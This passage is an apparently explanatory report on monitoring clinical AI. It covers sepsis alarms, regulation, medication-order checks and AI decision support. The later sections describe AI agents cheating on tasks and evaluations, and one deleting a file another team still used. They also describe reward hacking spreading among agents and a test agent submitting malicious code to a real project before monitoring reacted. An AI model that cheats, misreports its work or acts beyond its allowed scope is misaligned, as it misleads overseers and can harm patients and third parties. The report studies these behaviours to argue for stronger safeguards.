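With $p = 0.25$ and $n = 400$, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. Suppose the true share falls to 20 percent. A hospital that investigates when the monthly figure is more than two standard deviations below normal, under 20.7 percent, will notice in less than two months on average. It will also investigate needlessly about once in four years. If it waits for a drop of three standard deviations, needless investigations almost disappear, but the average delay grows to more than four months. A small hospital with 40 alerts a month would need about a year even with the two-standard-deviation rule, so small hospitals may have to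 pool their data.

If the investigation confirms a problem, the quickest remedy is often to roll back to an earlier version. This works only if the earlier version still runs and staff know how well it performs on current patients. At the hospitals in the Wong study, for example, the old alarm kept calculating scores in the background after the new one took over. If no version is good enough, the hospital has to switch the alarm off and have nurses screen patients by hand.

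### Which Epic Sepsis Model?

The most widely debated sepsis alarm comes from Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical records software. Studies of it seem to disagree, partly because they tested different models. Version 1, from 2018, is a weighted sum of patient data with the same weights in every hospital. Version 2, from November 2022, combines many small decision trees and learns from each hospital's own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* calls both versions the Early Detection of Sepsis Model.

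Two critical studies from the University of Michigan tested version 1. In the first, Karandeep Singh and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The alarm flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It therefore detected 33 percent of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not already received timely antibiotics, so it could have sped up treatment for at most 7 percent of all sepsis patients.

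Epic had reported much better results. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Singh's explanation that the company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. It had this fault from the start, but a hospital that checked outcomes in the first few months would have found it.

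In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how far the model's risk scores followed doctors' suspicions. They evaluated the model on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9 percent of them with sepsis, and repeated the evaluation with fewer and fewer of its predictions. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a patient without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

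| Predictions included | Ranking score | Sepsis patients flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was no more informative than picking a patient at random. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions. For example, an order for antibiotics raises the score but gives no new information to the doctor who wrote it.

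The last row may be somewhat too harsh. The first sign of treatment was a lactate test in 47 percent of the sepsis cases, and doctors also order lactate tests for other reasons. The model also has less data early in a stay. But the ranking score was still only 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues excluded just the predictions made after a blood culture order, so the main conclusion holds.

### Is version 2 better?

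Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 had ranking scores between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for version 1. When the team excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, version 2's ranking scores fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so it does more than repeat what doctors already suspect.

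It still produces many false alarms. The figures above count a visit as a success if even one score exceeded the threshold in time, and a typical patient at Michigan received 93 scores. Staff who responded to every high score would have to check 21 to 35 of them to find one case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. People stop responding to alarms like these. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

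Performance also depends heavily on the hospital. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. The data came from the period right after each site had tuned the model to its own patients, so they are weak evidence of how the model will perform several years later.

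### A favourable result that is hard to believe

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports large benefits from Epic's alarm in one health system. It compares 86,884 hospital stays from the 14 months before clinicians could see the scores with 14,254 from the four months afterwards, August to December 2024. The dates suggest that the health system was using version 2, but the study's abstract does not specify the version, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

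The study is quasi-experimental, which means nobody assigned patients to the alarm at random. The researchers trained statistical models on the earlier stays to predict what would have happened later without the alarm.

| | Expected without the alarm | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stays | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Patients given antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

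The estimate implies that the alarm prevented a third of all deaths in hospital, including those from heart attacks and cancer. In the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 36 and 54 percent of the patients who died had sepsis. If the share was similar here and the alarm helped only these patients, it would have had to prevent roughly 60 to 90 percent of their deaths. An alarm that speeds up existing treatment is very unlikely to do that.

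Healthier patients are a more plausible explanation for much of the difference. Sepsis was less common in the later period, and four months in one year are a poor match for the 14 months before. The statistical models adjust only for differences they capture, and they can drift like any other model. If admissions or record-keeping changed in 2024, the predicted death rate would be wrong, and the error would look like an effect of the alarm. The COMPOSER study had the same weakness but estimated a much smaller benefit. The alarm may be useful, but the result doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that it is safe and effective.

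### TREWS: acted-on and ignored alerts

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University. According to Scientific American, about 2,000 clinicians at five hospitals used it over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters, 17,000 of which involved sepsis. The main result, as Healthcare Dive describes it, is that sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18 percent less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

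A comparison like this can suggest a benefit where none exists. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. Half have typical symptoms and a 10 percent risk of death. The other half have a 20 percent risk and several illnesses at once, which makes their sepsis harder to recognise. Clinicians quickly confirm 350 alerts in the typical group and 200 in the complicated one. Suppose also that confirming an alert has no effect on survival.

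| | Alert confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical patients | 35 deaths among 350 | 15 deaths among 150 |
| Complicated patients | 40 deaths among 200 | 60 deaths among 300 |
| All patients | 75 deaths among 550 (13.6%) | 75 deaths among 450 (16.7%) |

Mortality is 18 percent lower among patients with a confirmed alert, although the alert had no effect. The difference is again due to confounding, which statistical adjustment can't fully remove if the records omit how hard a case was to recognise or how well staffed the team was. The TREWS result may still reflect a real benefit, but the comparison can't separate that benefit from differences in case difficulty or staffing.

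Randomly assigning patients to care with or without alerts would avoid the problem. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues did this in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, before Epic released version 2. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients received antibiotics sooner with the alerts. Even an alarm with many errors can apparently prompt faster treatment, though faster antibiotics don't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

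The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the commercial version of TREWS on 30 April 2026. The developer, Bayesian Health (2026), announced the clearance on 12 May, calling it the first for an alarm that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. This type of clearance means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. It does not mean the FDA has confirmed the 18 percent reduction in deaths.

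The existing device was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction from up to 22 inputs after a doctor orders a blood culture. The new device uses 115 inputs and covers adults whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. According to the FDA's summary (2026), clinicians should not rely on the new device's flag alone, and the company has not validated it for children, maternity patients or unstable trauma patients. The device's inputs include medications and consultation orders, so hospitals should check the accuracy of the predictions it makes before treatment begins, as Kamran and colleagues did for Epic's model.

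### What regulators ask for

A manufacturer that improves a cleared device may have to apply to the FDA again. This discourages risky changes, but it also delays the retraining that a drifting model needs. To avoid this delay, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a sepsis alarm might exclude extending it to children but allow yearly retraining if the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one on a fixed set of test patients.

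In June 2026 the FDA (2026) published an order creating a category for image-measurement software with such a plan. The device specifications must list the planned modifications, according to the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The cleared version of TREWS has no authorised plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database. A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes, so it does not help when the hospital changes and the model stays the same.

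Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened a trial scheme called the AI Airlock in 2024. Companies in the scheme test medical AI products under the supervision of the regulator and the health service, so regulators can find gaps in their rules before many hospitals use such products. Newton's Tree, a company in the pilot, brought a service for monitoring other companies' AI after installation.

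The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can stop them, collect performance data throughout their life, and report serious incidents. Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to monitor it and suspend it if they find it may be dangerous. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. European law already requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale, so hospital software has some supervision in the meantime.

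### Who watches, and who can switch it off

Rules for manufacturers don't ensure that anyone in the hospital monitors the system. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, because a hospital may have a monitoring committee that a research paper doesn't mention. Yesil also doesn't identify the review by author or journal, which makes the finding hard to check. But if researchers leave oversight out of their reports, other hospitals can't learn from them how to organise it.

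Some hospitals now plan how they would turn a system off before they start using it. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports this from Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other hospital technology managers. Their statements are weak evidence of how common the practice is, but the idea is sound, because the decision to turn a system off is easier if the hospital has already settled which results would trigger it and who has the authority to act at any hour.

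Epic's alarm shows why this needs settling early. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 four years after the first Michigan study, even though a better version had been available for almost three years. Removing an alarm can be dangerous if nurses have stopped looking for sepsis on their own. This is another reason to schedule regular periods without the alarm, with extra staff on duty.

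## Do these tools work for language models and AI agents?

A sepsis alarm turns a patient's data into one number. A language model can write a paragraph of advice about any patient, and an agent, which is a language model connected to other software, can also search records, send messages or place orders. Much of the mathematics behind safety filters does not apply to language models or agents.

A filter for a car needs a state, a model of how the state changes, and a failure set. The car's position and speed are enough to work out whether it can still stop, but no short list of variables captures the state of a conversation with a patient, and no equation predicts what the patient will do after reading the advice. Nobody can write a margin function that turns negative exactly when advice becomes harmful, since "take two tablets" may help one patient and poison another. *Science of Safe AI*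 describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and treatment recommendations than for robots. It adds that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, and that a monitor has no correct answers to check outputs against during operation.

A failure set is easier to define when the output is a software action with fixed fields. For example, a drug order names a patient, a drug, a dose and a frequency, and an ordinary program can check each field against a rule. Engineers can use such rules to define part of the failure set, but never all of it.

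### Instructions and enforced limits

A developer can write a rule into the model's instructions, such as "never order more than the maximum dose". Training makes the model likely to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will. An enforced limit is a separate program that sits between the agent and the ordering system and rejects any order above the maximum, whatever the model writes.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much instructions reduce cheating. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises with three versions of the instructions and examined all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent without a rule against it and 8.5 percent under the strictest version, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A few models cheated more often after the warning. Instructions are therefore worth having, but they don't reliably prevent cheating.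 These rates are for hacking exercises and may be very different for hospital work.

An enforced limit works only if the agent has no other way to take the restricted action. An agent in a hospital, for example, should not have its own password for the ordering system. The check should read the patient's allergies from the medical record, not from the agent's summary, and refuse the order if the data are missing. Engineers can also restrict other actions by giving the agent read-only access or requiring a person to approve anything that can't be undone. Such limits directly reduce the agent's usefulness, since an agent with read-only access can't place orders.

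### An agent that drafts medication orders

Suppose an agent drafts orders and a fixed check examines each one before it reaches the pharmacy. The order is for an ingredient $g$, with $q$ milligrams per dose and $n$ doses a day. Let $M_g$ be the maximum daily dose, $A$ the ingredients that the patient's record lists as allergies, and $C$ the ingredients in the patient's current orders. The check accepts the order only if

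$$nq \le M_g, \qquad g \notin A, \qquad g \notin C.$$

| Draft order | Result |
|---|---|
| Paracetamol, 1 g six times a day, with a maximum of 4 g a day | Stopped |
| Amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists it as an allergy | Stopped |
| Ibuprofen for a patient who already has an order for it | Stopped |
| Hydroxyzine 25 mg, an antihistamine, instead of hydralazine 25 mg, which lowers blood pressure | Passes |
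| A normal dose for a patient whose kidneys can't clear the drug | Passes |
| The right drug for the wrong patient | Usually passes |
| No order for a drug that the patient needs | Passes, because there is nothing to check |

The first three results hold for any language model, no matter how bad, just as a safety filter protects a car under any driving policy. But they depend on the records. If a doctor mentioned the amoxicillin allergy only in a free-text note, $A$ does not contain it and the order passes. If the record says "penicillin", the check needs a table that lists amoxicillin as a penicillin.

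More rules would catch more errors. A limit adjusted for kidney function would stop the fifth order, and a rule that every drug must match a recorded diagnosis might stop the fourth. But if the agent has also misread the diagnosis, the wrong drug will match it.

Refusing an order is also a worse fallback than stopping a car, because a patient with a severe infection may die without an antibiotic. The check therefore has to pass refused orders to a doctor or pharmacist quickly.

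Suppose the agent drafts 10,000 orders and 100 are wrong, 40 of which break a rule. Of the 9,900 correct orders, 2 percent also break a rule, but for a good reason, such as a high dose of morphine for a dying patient who has grown tolerant to it. The check stops 238 orders, of which only 40, or 17 percent, are wrong, and it misses the other 60 wrong orders. As with sepsis alarms, staff may start to override every stop. A hospital could have the check absolutely refuse only doses that are never right and let a doctor override the other rules.

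### AI Consult in Nairobi

The 60 wrong orders that pass every rule are errors of judgement, and another language model might catch some of them. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to review its clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

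Whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model reads the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda had earlier used fixed rules for some common conditions. Within a year, these rules and other quality measures raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40 percent to more than 90 percent. But the rules covered few conditions, and clinicians still made many errors in diagnosis and treatment.

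In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to AI Consult. The study reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had involved the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results for the main period, which followed a month of familiarisation.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
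|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22–41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% |

The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. Together with the 13 percent reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57 to 49 percent. That is a useful improvement, but raters still judged almost half the visits to have a treatment error.

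The physicians' ratings are an uncertain standard, because two physicians who rated the same record agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on whether it contained a treatment error. They also judged written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect only the longer notes. A stronger test is to have a second doctor examine the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this design in two Nigerian clinics, with laboratory tests as a further check.

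Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those in the AI Consult group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 40 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were among the authors.

Warnings alone had little effect at first. During the familiarisation month, clinicians often left the problem behind a red warning uncorrected, and the reduction in treatment errors was not statistically significant. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their response to warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent, but stayed at about 40 percent among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings.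 The extra attention also made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

AI Consult also missed some errors. In one case, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and the model did not suggest an alternative. A fixed rule would stop such a prescription every time, provided the record showed the pregnancy and the rule listed the drug. Rules and a reviewing model catch different errors, so a clinic has good reason to use both.

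### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested almost the same tool with patients' health as the main outcome (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it.

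The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. However, the confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. A large effect on short-term treatment failure is unlikely.

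As in the earlier study, the records looked better when the clinician had used the tool. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 US cents lower per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. Not following it fully may have protected patients from some bad advice, but the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

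University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to it. But by the $3/p$ rule, seeing no such harm in 4,693 patients is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 1,560. At Penda, which has about 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean up to about 250 patients harmed each year. Agweyu and colleagues themselves warn that the trial could not detect rare harms.

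### When a high score hides a wrong altitude

A fixed check also needs correct input. If a language model turns speech into an order and outputs 250 instead of 240, the check examines the wrong number and may approve it. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of error in air traffic control. The team, led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, presented the work in October.

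Eight language models each read 500 transcribed instructions from air traffic controllers to pilots and had to extract the action and its details, such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude and any condition. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of details the model found with the share of its answers that were right, and gives every kind of detail equal weight.

To reflect the consequences of errors, the researchers asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious each kind would be. Callsigns, runways and altitudes received a weight of 1, radio frequencies 0.4 and the name of the next controller 0.2. For each action, the new score is

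$$S = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of detail $i$, $m_i$ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001. If the model gets the action itself wrong, the score is zero.

In one example, the model gives a flight level of 250 instead of 240. A simple weighted average is 0.68 because most of the instruction is right, but the new score is 0.02. When the model instead names the wrong controller, the weighted average is 0.92 and the new score is 0.39.

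| Model | F1 | New score | Every required detail correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without examples | 0.74 | 0.54 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with rules and examples | 0.77 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, without examples | 0.31 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary further training | 0.70 | 0.52 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, training weighted by consequence | 0.77 | 0.69 | 58% |

The last two rows show a real gain from teaching the model which details matter most, and F1 improved as well. The gap between F1 and the new score is harder to interpret because its size depends on the researchers' choice of $\epsilon$. If the missed details carry a share $f$ of the total weight, the formula reduces to about $\epsilon^f$. Varying $\epsilon$ barely changed the ranking of the models, though, and the new score correlated better with controllers' opinions than F1 did (0.68 versus 0.44).

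In the last column, even the best result had something wrong or missing in 39 percent of instructions. Some of these errors were harmless, such as a correct heading filed with a neighbouring phrase. Newer models would probably do better, but a controller would have to check everything produced by a system with an error rate anywhere near this.

Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, reports that a model could score perfectly on meaning and still get the runway or altitude wrong. The paper's altitude example is less extreme, but the concern is valid because a high average can hide a few dangerous errors.

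In a second test, models had to judge whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly. Of the 1,000 replies, 700 contained a deliberate error, so a program that called every reply wrong would be right 70 percent of the time. Without examples or further training, the models scored between 71 and 79 percent. Two of them were almost equally good at extracting details, but one underestimated the danger in 46 percent of replies and the other in 5 percent. Further training raised the scores of three small models to about 94 percent, though they still underestimated the danger in 6 to 8 percent of replies. Real pilots make errors far less often than this, so these figures don't show how many errors a system would miss in a working day.

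Having a model act as the controller is harder still. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in longer exchanges and found that their errors accumulated. The best setup scored 0.31 out of 1 for similarity to a human controller's words. This measure is crude, since a different phrase can be equally safe, but the paper sensibly recommends keeping the models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages or screen recordings.

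### Agents that cheat

Besides making mistakes, an agent can complete a task in a way its user would not accept. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in this way in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

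A hospital choosing an agent should take the nearly eightyfold difference in cheating rates seriously. It should also repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model, because rates vary widely even among one company's models. The best model's rate of 0.8 percent could be higher or lower in a hospital, where the tasks, software and supervision are different. The rate also doesn't measure harm, which could range from wasted time to a patient's death. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that such behaviour matters more where the stakes are higher. That is a good reason to test for it there, but the tracker's scenarios don't show whether a model cheats more or less often when a life depends on the result.

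The medication check would not catch most cheating. For example, an agent could mark a patient's drug review as complete without doing it, and no order would break a rule. A pharmacist would have to repeat a random sample of the reviews to find out.

Cheating also makes tests less reliable as evidence for a safety case. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. In the exercises that Kouremetis studied, models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. A hospital that looked only at the pass rate would overestimate what the agent can do.

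Results for a single agent may not hold for a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Models that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. If hospital agents share a record of their work, rejecting a bad entry may not be enough, and the software should also hide it from the other agents.

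### A test that reached a real project

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, an agent submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm and staff began to investigate within minutes, but the code had already reached the project. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

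The incident does not imply that a medical agent would attack patients. It happened during a hacking test, and AISI points out that frontier models are not available to the public under these conditions.

It does show a weakness of monitoring that matters in a hospital or factory. Even if staff start to investigate within minutes, a patient may already have received the wrong drug.

An enforced limit on drug doses or on the force of a robot arm blocks any action that would exceed it, as long as the agent can't change the limit. Engineers should therefore run the check on separate equipment, as Google does in its data centres, and give the agent no access to the check's settings.
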